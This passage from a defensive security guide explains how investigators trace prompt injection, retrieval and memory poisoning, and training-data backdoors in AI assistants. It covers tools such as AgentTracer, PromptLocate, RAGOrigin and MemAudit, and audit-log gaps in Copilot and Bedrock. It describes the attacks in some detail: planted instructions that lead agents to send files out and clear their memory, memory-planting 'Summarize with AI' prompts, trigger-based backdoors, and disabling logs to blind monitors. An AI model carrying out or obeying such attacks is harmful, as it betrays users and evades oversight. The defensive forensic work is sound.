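| Codex | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 45% | 50% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| ARGUS | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |

Some of the other systems do badly partly because they were built for a different job, such as blocking an action before it happens. Yao and colleagues also had to rebuild the systems that had no complete public implementation, and a rebuilt system may perform worse than the original. They used the same language model, deepseek-v4-flash, for every method that needed one. The results for Codex and OpenClaw are useful to a firm without a special tool. An ordinary agent that reads the raw log finds the point of entry about seven times in ten but misses more than half of the attack.

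AgentTracer's errors had two main causes. The language model sometimes misread the agent's reasoning or failed to recognise that two names meant the same thing, which put an arrow in the wrong place. Agents also depart from their instructions without any attack. In 100 logs with no injection, 25 of 394 arrows were real departures by the agent, and AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of the other 369 (3.5%) as departures.

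The researchers did not run the full trace on those harmless logs, because the logs contained no bad action to start from. The tests therefore don't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly attribute the user's or the agent's own actions to an injection. That matters in a disciplinary case, where an employee might say a planted instruction made the assistant send the file.

### What the log has to contain

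AgentTracer depends on a record of the agent's reasoning, which many firms don't have. Claude's exported transcripts, for example, leave it out. In the closest test of this situation, a graph linking each call to the next in time replaced the graph of decisions. Accuracy in identifying the point of entry fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of malicious calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. Written reasoning may also misrepresent why a model acted. AgentTracer matches the reasoning to calls that took place, which removes plans the agent never carried out but can't correct a false reason for a real call.

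The method also assumes that nobody has altered the log. In the release-page attack the agent cleared its own working memory, which would have erased the evidence of the key if the log had been stored there. Tarnbrook should store its traces where the assistant has no permission to change or delete them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found reports of a way to detect tampering for only a few of the systems they surveyed.

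AgentTracer can trace only attacks that lead to a tool call. If an injected instruction makes the assistant leave a price increase out of a summary, there is no bad action to trace back from. An attack can also hide inside a single call. For example, a script run by one call can change files or contact outside servers without further calls, so investigators would need the computer's own records of files and network connections. AgentTracer also drops failed calls because they changed nothing, but they are still worth reading, since a blocked attempt can reveal what the attacker wanted.

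The instruction may also have arrived in an earlier conversation and been stored in the assistant's memory. Yao and colleagues tested 45 such cases and found the point of entry in more than 85% of them, but they consider the sample too small to generalize from.

Some applications record much less than AgentTracer needs. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, studied programs whose code fixes the order of the steps. A log might show that such a program searched the web but not which line of code brought in the injected text. In one research assistant, 1,518 function calls remained possible sources after the log had ruled out others. The researchers' tool, Origin, traces how data could flow through the source code, and an analyst narrows down the candidates with queries. In eight incidents across five applications, analysts using Origin identified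 the correct call each time, usually with two queries for each stage of the attack. Developers can then add a log entry at that call. Origin doesn't cover agents that choose their own next step, as Tarnbrook's assistant does.

### Finding the passage inside the text

Even after finding the right log entry, an analyst may have to search a 40-page contract for the injected instruction. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the injected passage. The method needs neither the agent's reasoning nor access to the attacked model, and it can work when the injected text changed only an answer.

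First, PromptLocate splits the text into segments, starting a new one where the meaning of neighbouring words changes sharply. It then uses a detector trained on fragments of planted instructions to test the text from the beginning up to a given segment, and finds the earliest point at which the detector raises a flag. It doesn't test each segment alone because half an instruction may look harmless.

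PromptLocate uses a binary search to keep the number of tests small. Suppose a contract has 64 segments and the planted instruction becomes recognisable in segment 41. PromptLocate tests the first 32 segments, which are clean, and then the first 48, which aren't. Testing the first 40, 44, 42 and 41 narrows the search down to segment 41, after six tests instead of 64. The method removes that segment and repeats the search until the rest of the text is clean.

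Finally, PromptLocate looks for planted material that follows an instruction, such as a fake quotation for the model to repeat. This material may contain no command for a detector to recognise, so PromptLocate checks whether including it makes the later text less predictable to a small language model. If so, this suggests that the material doesn't belong there.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on reviews of 30 products. Each product had seven genuine reviews and three planted ones. Together, the planted reviews contained an instruction to make an AI summary complain of poor quality. One version hid the instruction with hand-written tricks, and the other used NeuralExec, which generates the wording by computer. The summary repeated the complaint for 9 of the 30 products in the first version and 17 in the second. Each cell below gives the share of genuine reviews wrongly flagged, then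 the share of planted reviews missed.

| Method | Hand-written tricks | NeuralExec |
|---|---|---|
| Standard detector, one review at a time | 60%, 69% | 19%, 82% |
| Retrained detector, one review at a time | 44%, 32% | 68%, 64% |
| PromptLocate | 1%, 2% | 0%, 4% |

Testing reviews together accounted for most of the difference, because the attacker had split one instruction across three of them. The test was small and used the same planted instruction for every product, but PromptLocate also did well on larger sets of attacks. Across seven kinds of attack in a public benchmark, the overlap between the passage it found and the planted one was 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods that score how much each segment influenced the output reached only 0.21 to 0.78, even though they had access to the attacked model. On AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, PromptLocate found at least 90% of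 the planted words in three settings, but only 73% in a simulated Slack workspace.

PromptLocate can find only the injected text that its detector recognises, so it might miss an email like the one in EchoLeak, which seemed to address a human reader. It also has little to detect when the planted text is a false statement instead of an instruction. In an example from Jia and colleagues, an attacker adds a complaint about the storyline to a favourable book review. The AI system may then rate the review as negative, though nothing in the text instructs it to.

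### From the source to the rest of the damage

AgentTracer doesn't trace past the bad action it started from, so the analyst has to look for any further effects. At Tarnbrook, that means reading the rest of the buyer's run, then searching the log for every other run that opened Orrin's email or another copy of the planted paragraph. Metadata is enough to find runs that opened the same file or message, but finding copies elsewhere requires a log that includes the text.

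Some of the damage may not appear in the assistant's log. In the release-page attack, the log would show the agent registering the key, but only GitHub's records would show what the attacker did with it afterwards. The team should revoke the key first and then check those records for every connection and code change since the key was registered.

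## How can logs reveal poisoned data?

Poisoned data tends to leave a normal-looking but wrong answer in the log, whereas an injected instruction often leaves an odd action, such as an email that nobody asked for. In the earlier example of the altered pump manual, the assistant quoted the right document accurately but gave a limit of 25 bar instead of 16. An analyst has to connect the wrong answer to the moment somebody corrupted the data, and different systems usually record those two events.

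The records an analyst needs depend on what the attacker corrupted. Fine-tuning, in the third row of the table, means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

| Target | Example at Tarnbrook | Record of the planting | Record that links it to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | An edited pump manual | File-change log, with the old versions | Identifier and version of every document that the assistant retrieved |
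| Agent's memory | A saved note that favours one supplier | Log of memory writes, with the source of each note | Log of memory reads |
| Training or fine-tuning data | Planted examples among old support tickets | Origin and hash of each file | Model version behind each answer, and the files that went into that version |

### Comparing wrong answers with the rest

Suppose the assistant answers 400 technical questions in a month, and engineers report 20 of the answers as wrong. The assistant retrieved the general product handbook for 16 of those 20, which looks suspicious. But it also retrieved the handbook for 300 of the other 380 answers, because the handbook touches on almost everything. Document A, a manual for one pump, has a very different pattern:

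| Document | Wrong answers that used it | Other answers that used it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 30 of 380 (7.9%) | 11.4 |
| Product handbook | 16 of 20 (80%) | 300 of 380 (78.9%) | 1.0 |

The ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. A ratio near 1 means the assistant retrieves the document about as often for good answers as for bad ones.

Document A's ratio is unlikely to be due to chance. The assistant retrieved the document 48 times, so if errors fell at random, two or three of the wrong answers would have used it, not 18. The ratio is only a lead, though, because poisoning is one of several possible causes. The manual may describe a complicated pump that the assistant often gets wrong, or it may simply be out of date. The false figure could also be in a spare-parts list that the assistant nearly always retrieves with the manual, in which case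 both documents would have similar ratios.

Unreported errors distort the ratio too. If 10 of the 30 unreported answers that used document A were also wrong, the true ratio would be about 17. Rarely used documents cause the opposite problem, because their ratios can be high by chance. Suppose the knowledge base has 5,000 documents that the assistant retrieved exactly twice in the month. Even if none of them contributed to the errors, about 12 would appear only in wrong answers, which gives an infinite ratio. An analyst should therefore require a minimum number of retrievals, perhaps ten, before relying on a ratio.

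An attacker can stay under that minimum by spreading the false figure over several documents. If six near-identical service notes contained it and the assistant retrieved one note per answer, using each equally often, each note would appear in only three of the 18 answers. To counter this, the analyst can calculate the ratio for groups of documents, such as all those that one account uploaded in one week.

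To test the lead, the analyst compares document A with its previous version and looks up who changed it and when. An edit to a pressure limit by someone in purchasing would be hard to explain. The analyst then removes document A from a test copy of the knowledge base and asks the 18 questions again, several times each because the assistant's answers vary. If the errors disappear, the document caused them, but an honest misprint would have the same effect. Distinguishing a misprint from an attack requires the edit history and probably a conversation with the editor.

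The comparison also depends on somebody noticing the errors, and an engineer who reads "25 bar" has little reason to doubt it. Tarnbrook could ask the assistant 50 safety questions with known answers every week and treat any changed answer as an error report.

### Tracing poisoned texts from one wrong answer

Researchers have built tools that start from a single wrong answer instead of a month of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a system called RAGForensics. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the technical name for answering questions with the help of a knowledge base. The system works as follows:

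1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer.
2. The system retrieves the five texts that best match the question.
3. A language model judges whether each text pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
4. The system sets aside the texts that do, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until it has five texts that the model considers harmless.

The repetition matters because attackers often plant spare copies. If Tarnbrook deleted only the documents in the log entry for the wrong answer, a spare that had ranked sixth would move up and produce the same error the next day.

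The researchers tested the system with three kinds of attack on three public sets of questions, planting five texts for each target question. In every combination, it classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. It can also show that nobody poisoned the data. If the answer stays the same after the system has removed every suspect text, the model probably learned the error in training. The system can't trace attacks that aim for random wrong answers, because any one answer is then too weakly connected to the planted texts.

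Several of the same researchers soon found a more serious weakness. Some attackers put instructions in the planted texts, and these can mislead the language model that does the judging. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, report that RAGForensics missed 79% of the planted texts on one dataset and 87% on another under an attack called Phantom. Their replacement, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It gives each candidate text a score that combines three measurements:

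- how closely the text matches the question in the search system
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text
- how likely the small model is to produce the wrong answer after reading the text

The system then splits the candidates into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and labels the high-scoring group as poisoned. Across nine attacks and five datasets, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed at most about 1% of planted ones. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a powerful machine and cost a fraction of a cent. But this split always produces a "poisoned" group, even if there was no attack, so an investigator has to determine separately whether an attack occurred.

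In all these tests, the attacker wrote whole texts so that the search would retrieve them for one particular question. But in the altered pump manual, only one number is false. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) argues that tracing an error to a document is often too coarse, since the poison can be a short phrase in a long passage, and proposes tracing it to individual characters. A firm that keeps old versions of its documents can often find the altered text more easily by comparing the current version with the last one.

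A firm could also check the retrieved texts before the assistant answers. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that looks for words that strongly influence the model in several of the retrieved documents. An attacker who plants five texts with the same false answer tends to produce this pattern. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it only suits firms that run an open model themselves.

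With balanced settings, TRACE caught about 88% of poisoned sets of documents and wrongly flagged 13% of harmless ones. If all of Tarnbrook's 100,000 daily interactions searched the knowledge base, that would mean about 13,000 false alarms a day. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, TRACE raised false alarms 39% of the time. That is a problem for a business, since a good knowledge base should contain several documents that agree. TRACE would probably miss the single altered manual, because with these settings the influential words have to recur in four of the five retrieved documents.

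### When the log doesn't name the document

These methods are for investigators who already suspect the knowledge base. Cai and colleagues, whose Origin tool was discussed earlier, describe a case in which the investigator first had to work out whether the knowledge base was the source of the problem. GPT-Researcher is an open-source program that searches the web and a knowledge base of documents, then writes a report. A user asked it whether Nvidia's share price was going up and received a report with false information, although the program had handled other tasks correctly. The investigator considered whether the model had invented the information, or whether somebody had manipulated a web page or poisoned the knowledge base.

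The log listed the question, the research plan, the web pages that the program visited and its requests to the model's provider. These records ruled out fabrication by the model and manipulated web pages, which left the knowledge base as the remaining possible source. But the log didn't record individual function calls, so it couldn't show where the program had loaded the bad document.

The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content. The investigator matched log messages with the lines of code that wrote them and discarded the calls that could not have led to those lines. This eliminated only 20% of the calls, leaving 1,518. These were hard to tell apart because names such as "loader" reveal little about what the code loads, and inspecting them by hand would have taken hours.

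Origin groups the program's functions by the kind of information they handle. Some read from or act on the outside world, others read or write internal stores such as memory and the knowledge base, and others assemble the prompt. The investigator first asks which data could flow from an internal store through a prompt into the output. Origin returns a map of the functions involved. The investigator then picks a likely start and end point and asks for the exact path between them.

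In the GPT-Researcher case, this led to the line of code that loads a document from the knowledge base. If the program had logged the file's name there, the user could have deleted the right file from a collection of hundreds. Because it hadn't, the developers could only learn where to add the log entry.

Origin correctly traced eight incidents in five programs. Four of the incidents involved a poisoned knowledge base or memory. The initial queries reduced the data flow that the investigator had to consider to between 6% and 36% of the program's total. Three general code-analysis tools succeeded in only one of 24 attempts on the same incidents, even when given the correct start and end points, and that one attempt recovered too little of the path to identify the entry point.

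Origin needs the program's source code, and a developer has to label the functions that handle outside or internal information, which were 2% to 9% of the functions in the five programs. It covers only programs with fixed workflows, so Tarnbrook could use it on a weekly market report that its own developers had programmed, but not on its main assistant. The eight investigations were the researchers' own case studies, so they don't show how well an analyst new to the tool would do.

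### Memory poisoning can wait for weeks

Some assistants save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agent traces that an attack which reaches this memory does not end with the run in which it began. This makes an investigation harder, as one of the Origin incidents shows. An attacker sent a crafted chat message to a program called Quivr, which saved it in its chat history and later retrieved it during another conversation. The investigator had to trace the two runs separately and notice that both used the same database table.

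Microsoft (2026) found companies using memory in a similar way for advertising. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some of these prompts asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups. Free tools make such buttons easy to add to a website.

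The effect on assistants is less certain. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot. The count covers attempts and doesn't show how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction.

If one of these prompts did work on a Tarnbrook buyer, the evidence might look like this:

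| Date | Event | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 10:14 | The buyer clicks "Summarize with AI" on the blog of a company that makes pump seals | Email, browser or proxy log, with the prompt inside the link |
| 12 March, 10:14 | The assistant receives a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as the best source of seals | Content record, under the buyer's name |
| 12 March, 10:15 | The assistant saves a note | Log of memory writes |
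| 7 May, 15:30 | The buyer asks for a list of seal suppliers, and the assistant loads the note | Log of memory reads |
| 7 May, 15:30 | The assistant puts the company first | Content record, as an ordinary answer |

An analyst who examined only the May conversation would see a reasonable question and answer. The March prompt would also be misleading, because the log would show it as typed by the buyer. The conversations are 56 days apart, so if the firm relied on a log that expires after 30 days, as OpenAI's does, the evidence of the planting would be gone by the May conversation.

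Searching for the links is easier. Microsoft suggests looking for web addresses that lead to an AI assistant and contain words such as "remember", "trusted source", "in future conversations", "authoritative source" or "cite". It published searches for email, Teams messages and recorded clicks, and says that similar searches work on browser history and proxy logs, but a proxy log contains the prompt in the link only if the proxy decrypts traffic. The searches normally cover a week, and Microsoft's tool can extend them to 30 days of raw data, so a firm would have to run them regularly to avoid missing older clicks. A match shows only that somebody received or clicked a link, so the analyst has to check the assistant's saved notes to see whether the link changed them.

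### Recording what goes into memory and what comes out

An investigator can search for a memory read only if the system logged it. Some agents fetch notes by calling a tool, which leaves an entry in the tool-call log. In other systems, the surrounding software adds relevant notes to the prompt automatically, without a tool call. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) compared the two designs using a reconstruction of MINJA, a published attack that plants memories through ordinary conversation. A visible memory read preceded the harmful action in all 80 successful attacks when the agent used a tool, but in none of the 141 when the software added notes automatically. The remedy is fairly simple, since common monitoring standards already allow a program to log each retrieval as a separate event.

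However, a log of memory reads is more useful for tracing an incident than for discovering one. Leong initially proposed flagging any run in which an agent read its memory and then sent something out, but withdrew the idea in a later version of the paper. Across 13 models and 4,160 test runs, this pattern also appeared in 25% to 58% of harmless runs, because looking up a colleague's address and then emailing the colleague is ordinary work. If 1% of runs were attacks, fewer than 4% of the alerts would be real. Flagging outside addresses didn't solve the problem, because in one test it also flagged all 129 legitimate external emails.

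The log of memory writes should record where each note came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that stores, with every note, the agent that wrote it, the channel it used, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and a dated list of later changes. An investigator who finds one bad note can then look up everything else the same agent wrote. In the seal example, however, the buyer's own trusted assistant wrote the note, so the record would also have to include the web page or link that prompted it. Otherwise, the poisoned entry would look as reliable as the rest.

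There is some evidence that recording the source of each memory entry helps with the clean-up. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a standard format for memory operations that includes this record. Its developers planted 30 bad entries of five kinds in a memory store and compared seven ways of cleaning it, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how well it removed the bad entries, kept the useful ones and stopped the bad ones from coming back. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, and eliminated four of the five kinds of bad entry. The developers also created the test, and they acknowledge that their format can't stop a trusted agent from saving a bad note after reading an injected instruction.

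### Finding the memory that caused the harm

When the source fields are missing or unhelpful, an investigator has to work backward from the harm. *MemPoison* (2026) combines three records for each attack: the notes the system stored in memory, the notes it retrieved for the answer, and what changed after the researchers removed the planted note. With all three, an investigator can tell whether a bad note was never stored, was stored but not retrieved, was retrieved but made no difference, or changed the outcome, which is the only case where it explains a wrong answer.

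In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) use the removal test to search for poisoned notes. Their system starts with one or more harmful outputs and scores the notes in two ways. It deletes each retrieved note in turn, runs the agent again and measures how much the harm decreases. It also compares each note with similar ones and raises its score if it contradicts them. It then combines the scores and deletes the highest-ranked notes.

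The researchers tested this on a question-answering agent and a shopping agent, both under the MINJA attack. Some planted notes taught the question-answering agent to give the wrong option whenever a question contained the word "food". Others steered shoppers who wanted a toothbrush to a particular company's product. The table shows how often the attack still worked with GPT-4o after the researchers had deleted the same number of notes by different methods:

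| Notes deleted | Question answering | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 83% |
| Those that the agent retrieved most often | 67% | 69% |
| Highest-ranked after deletion and rerunning only | 32% | 48% |
| Highest-ranked on the combined score | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the most frequently retrieved notes barely helped because, like the popular handbook in the earlier example, a note can be retrieved often without being poisoned. Deleting one note at a time can miss the cause when two notes carry the same instruction, just as removing one email at a time can, because the other copy still has its effect. The comparison between notes partly makes up for this.

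The method stopped working when poisoned notes became common, because the planted notes then agreed with one another and no longer stood out. When a quarter of the notes were poisoned, the attack on the question-answering agent succeeded 60% of the time even after the clean-up, and when half were poisoned, it succeeded 90% of the time. The researchers suggest restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory in such cases, which a firm can do only if it has kept one.

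The 0% result also depended on how the system weighted the two scores. When the deletion test got 80% of the weight instead of 60%, the question-answering attack still succeeded 29% of the time. Tan and colleagues warn that the system may flag the wrong notes if nobody logged which ones the agent retrieved.

### Training data: a few hundred documents can be enough

An attacker who tampers with training data often aims to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many planted documents this takes. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13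 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training).

Each planted document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

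The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier work assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For that model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, which would be much harder to plant unnoticed.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is more relevant to a firm like Tarnbrook. They taught models to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, not their share of the data. A large collection of harmless examples therefore gives a firm little protection.

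Anthropic says in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for much larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier research found harder to plant. In the study, further training on clean data also gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

### Why interaction logs miss a backdoor

The poisoned models behaved normally when the trigger was absent. Suppose Tarnbrook's assistant had such a backdoor and handled 100,000 interactions a day for a year. If nobody used the trigger, the backdoor would not affect any of the 36.5 million log entries, so an analyst could read every one, or run any detector on them, without finding evidence of it. Tests before release can also miss a backdoor if they don't include the trigger.

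Once the trigger appears in a prompt, a log that includes the text of prompts and answers becomes useful, because the trigger and the strange answer would be in the same entry. If there were several strange answers, an analyst could look for a phrase that appears in their prompts but not in others, much as with the retrieved documents, and then ask the model the same questions with and without the phrase.

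The log has to keep the prompt exactly as the model received it. In some of the experiments, phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. If Tarnbrook's software removed unusual characters or cut off long prompts before storing them, the analyst's copy might not contain the trigger, and running it again would produce a normal answer.

An attacker can also choose a subtler effect than gibberish. If the trigger made the assistant recommend a certain supplier, the answer would probably go unnoticed.

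### Keeping a record of where training data came from

Since interaction logs can show a backdoor only after somebody has used it, a firm that trains or fine-tunes a model also needs a record from before the training. Suppose Tarnbrook pays a contractor for 8,000 example conversations and uses them to fine-tune a model that drafts replies to customers. In the whole-life record of a model described earlier, the entry for that file would contain:

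- the contractor's name, the delivery date and the person at Tarnbrook who accepted the file
- a hash of the file
- every later edit, with the new hash and the reason
- the training runs that used the file, and the model version that each run produced

Just before training, a program calculates the hash again and compares it with the stored one. If somebody added 250 examples to the file after delivery, the hashes won't match and the run can stop. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since Tarnbrook first recorded its hash. If the planted examples were already in the contractor's file on delivery, the hashes would still match.

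The same check helps with datasets that consist of web addresses. If the publisher stored a hash of each page when it first collected the text, a firm that downloads the pages later can detect and discard any that someone has replaced. It may also discard some harmless pages, because websites change for many ordinary reasons.

Screening the examples for harmful content is worthwhile, but research in 2026 found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model behave harmfully. The record of origin is useful when screening fails. If the contractor admits three months later that an intruder had access to its systems, Tarnbrook can look up which model versions were trained on the file, withdraw them and train replacements without it. If the interaction log records model versions, the firm can then find the customers who received replies from the affected versions.

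When Tarnbrook buys a model, the vendor holds the training data records, and Tarnbrook usually can't inspect them. Tarnbrook can still log which model version produced each answer and save the vendor's notices of model changes. It can also repeat a fixed set of test questions after every change, although these will reveal a backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger.

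## How can the log itself fail?

An analyst can trace a wrong answer to an altered pump manual only if the log lists the documents the assistant retrieved. If the software never recorded the manual's name, or somebody deleted it later, the analyst will find nothing and may conclude that nothing happened. Someone can also turn off logging or send the records elsewhere, and text inside a record can mislead a program that reads it.

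### Copilot reads that left no file name

In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a product that relies on Microsoft's audit log. Korman noticed that when Microsoft 365 Copilot used a file's contents in an answer, the log sometimes didn't name the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account.

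Microsoft logs a file-access event when a person opens a file directly, but only a Copilot record when Copilot reads the file for them. Korman thinks this design is right, but it meant that the audit log had no other entry for the read when the Copilot record was incomplete. If Tarnbrook's sales manager had read 300 contracts through Copilot that summer, the log could have shown far fewer, and nobody could have corrected the count from the file-access events.

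Korman reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although according to Microsoft's case page the company was still trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft said a full fix would follow on 17 August. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found the same problem a year earlier. Bargury described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

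Microsoft rated the fault "important", one step below "critical", and told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose it. It also declined to issue a CVE number, the public reference that security teams use to follow known flaws. It first explained that it issues these numbers when customers have to act to protect themselves. When Korman pointed to Microsoft's published policy, the company replied that the fault was not critical. Korman accepts that this reply fits the policy but thinks customers needed to know, because some rely on the log to meet legal duties, such as those for health records. In the replies Korman quotes, Microsoft doesn't dispute that the fault existed, and heise's article has no separate comment from the company.

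Korman writes that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 has "a very real chance" of an incomplete log. The warning is fair, since Korman came across the fault by accident, but Korman did not estimate what share of reads went missing. A firm that still holds exported Copilot records from before that date should mark them as possibly incomplete. The period includes the months when EchoLeak was open, so a search for the internal files that Copilot read then could have missed some.

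The fix seems to have worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a retest in which the audit record again listed the files that Copilot had read. The copy of the conversation that Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox also listed them. An analyst can therefore compare the two lists, but both come from Copilot, so one fault could affect both.

Even without a second list, the stored text can reveal a gap. If an answer summarises the Orrin terms but the audit record names no file, either the buyer pasted the terms into the prompt, where they would be visible, or the record is incomplete.

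### Copilot Studio changes that left no record

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. In August 2025 researchers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, changed the settings of a test agent and looked for the matching audit records. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft logged the creation of the agent but none of these four changes, all of which its documentation listed:

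| Change to the agent | What a firm would fail to see |
|---|---|
| Its sign-in settings | Someone letting anonymous outsiders use the agent |
| Its link to Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service | Someone turning off the log of its conversations |
| The people who share it | Someone giving access to the wrong colleagues |
| The published version | Any of the other changes going live |

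The first two gaps make each other worse. Microsoft writes a Copilot interaction record only when the user has signed in. If an editor removed the sign-in requirement from Tarnbrook's pump-selection agent and turned off its conversation log, the firm would have no record of either change or of what outsiders then asked the agent.

Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated them "important" and had repaired all four by early October, which Datadog confirmed by repeating its tests. By 13 November logging was failing again for two of the four, the sign-in change and the Application Insights change. Microsoft promised another fix for mid-January. On 16 January Datadog found that one of the two events now appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but Datadog reported on 10 March that both events were still unreliable.

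Both companies may be right, because a fault can depend on the customer's region, licence or software version. Tarnbrook would have to find out how its own account behaves.

When records are missing for a period, Datadog suggests searching that period for sign-ins to Copilot Studio, calls to its API, and the creation or deletion of agents. These show who was working with agents, but not what they changed. Tarnbrook would also need to open each agent and check its current sign-in and logging settings by hand, which would miss any setting that somebody had changed and then restored.

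Event names can cause a similar gap. Datadog's search for the Application Insights change uses the name BotUpdateOperation-BotAppInsightsUpdate, but Microsoft lists it as BotAppInsightsUpdate. A rule that matches only one name exactly would miss records under the other, so it should accept both.

### Logging that someone turns off or redirects

On Amazon Bedrock, the customer controls the log of prompts and responses, so anyone with the right permission can delete the setting that produces it, or change the setting to send the records to storage that the firm doesn't monitor. *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026), a detection rule from the log-search software company Elastic, treats either change as a way to make every detector that reads those records ineffective.

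The Bedrock log records only calls to models, so it doesn't show when someone turns logging off. If an intruder deletes the logging setting at 02:10, the last entry might be from 02:08, and every rule that searches the log would keep running, find no suspicious prompts and raise no alerts.

The evidence is in CloudTrail, Amazon's separate log of actions in a customer's account, which records who made the change, from which network address and with what result. Elastic's rule searches it every five minutes. For an overwritten setting, an analyst has to read the new destination in the CloudTrail entry and check that the firm owns it. Elastic advises these further steps:

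1. Find out whether the account belongs to an approved administrator and whether a change request exists.
2. Look for model calls by the same account after the change, since the Bedrock log will not contain them.
3. Check whether anyone also interfered with CloudTrail or other security logs.
4. If nobody authorised the change, restore the setting, confirm that records arrive again, and treat anything sent to an unknown destination as exposed.

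The second step needs preparation because, according to Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for unsafe settings, CloudTrail by default records changes to Bedrock's settings but not calls to models. Unless the firm has set CloudTrail to record those calls too, the analyst will know when the log stopped but will need other records, such as the bill, to learn how much the intruder used the models.

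A firm should also check what each rule covers. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration* detects only deletion, so it would miss a redirected log. Like Splunk's rule for Copilot, it is off by default, runs hourly and leaves out the latest ten minutes, so a deletion at 10:51 would not produce an alert until noon. Both vendors warn that administrators make these changes legitimately during maintenance. Such changes should be rare, though, so even if most alerts were false alarms, a rule would produce only a few a year.

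Microsoft customers have a similar switch. They can't stop Copilot Studio from collecting activity data, but an administrator can turn off the audit log that makes that data available. The command that checks whether the log is on gives the right answer in one of Microsoft's two administration consoles but always returns "False" in the other. Turning auditing on can take up to an hour to have any effect (Bertram, 2026, *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*).

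### Records that someone changes afterwards

An intruder who gets into Tarnbrook's log storage, or an insider with administrator rights, could edit or delete the entries that record what they did. Append-only storage guards against this by accepting new records but preventing old ones from being changed or deleted for a set period. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, stops stored log files from being changed or deleted, according to the cloud security company Plerion.

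A hash chain doesn't prevent changes but reveals them, because a record's hash, its short code, changes whenever the text does. Storing one hash beside each record is a weak defence, because an intruder can delete a record together with its hash. In a chain, each code also depends on the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record i)

Here *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log of the Orrin incident has three records, and an intruder later edits the second. The codes below are invented and shortened; those produced by SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.

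| Record | Original text | Original code | Text after the edit | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:42:07 opened Orrin terms | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:42:09 opened price list | b04a | 09:42:09 opened delivery calendar | 19f3 |
| 3 | 09:42:11 sent email outside the firm | 5d92 | Unchanged | e6a8 |

The text of the third record stays the same, but its code changes because the calculation includes the second record's code. If the intruder edits the text and leaves the old codes in place, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 19f3 where the log has b04a.

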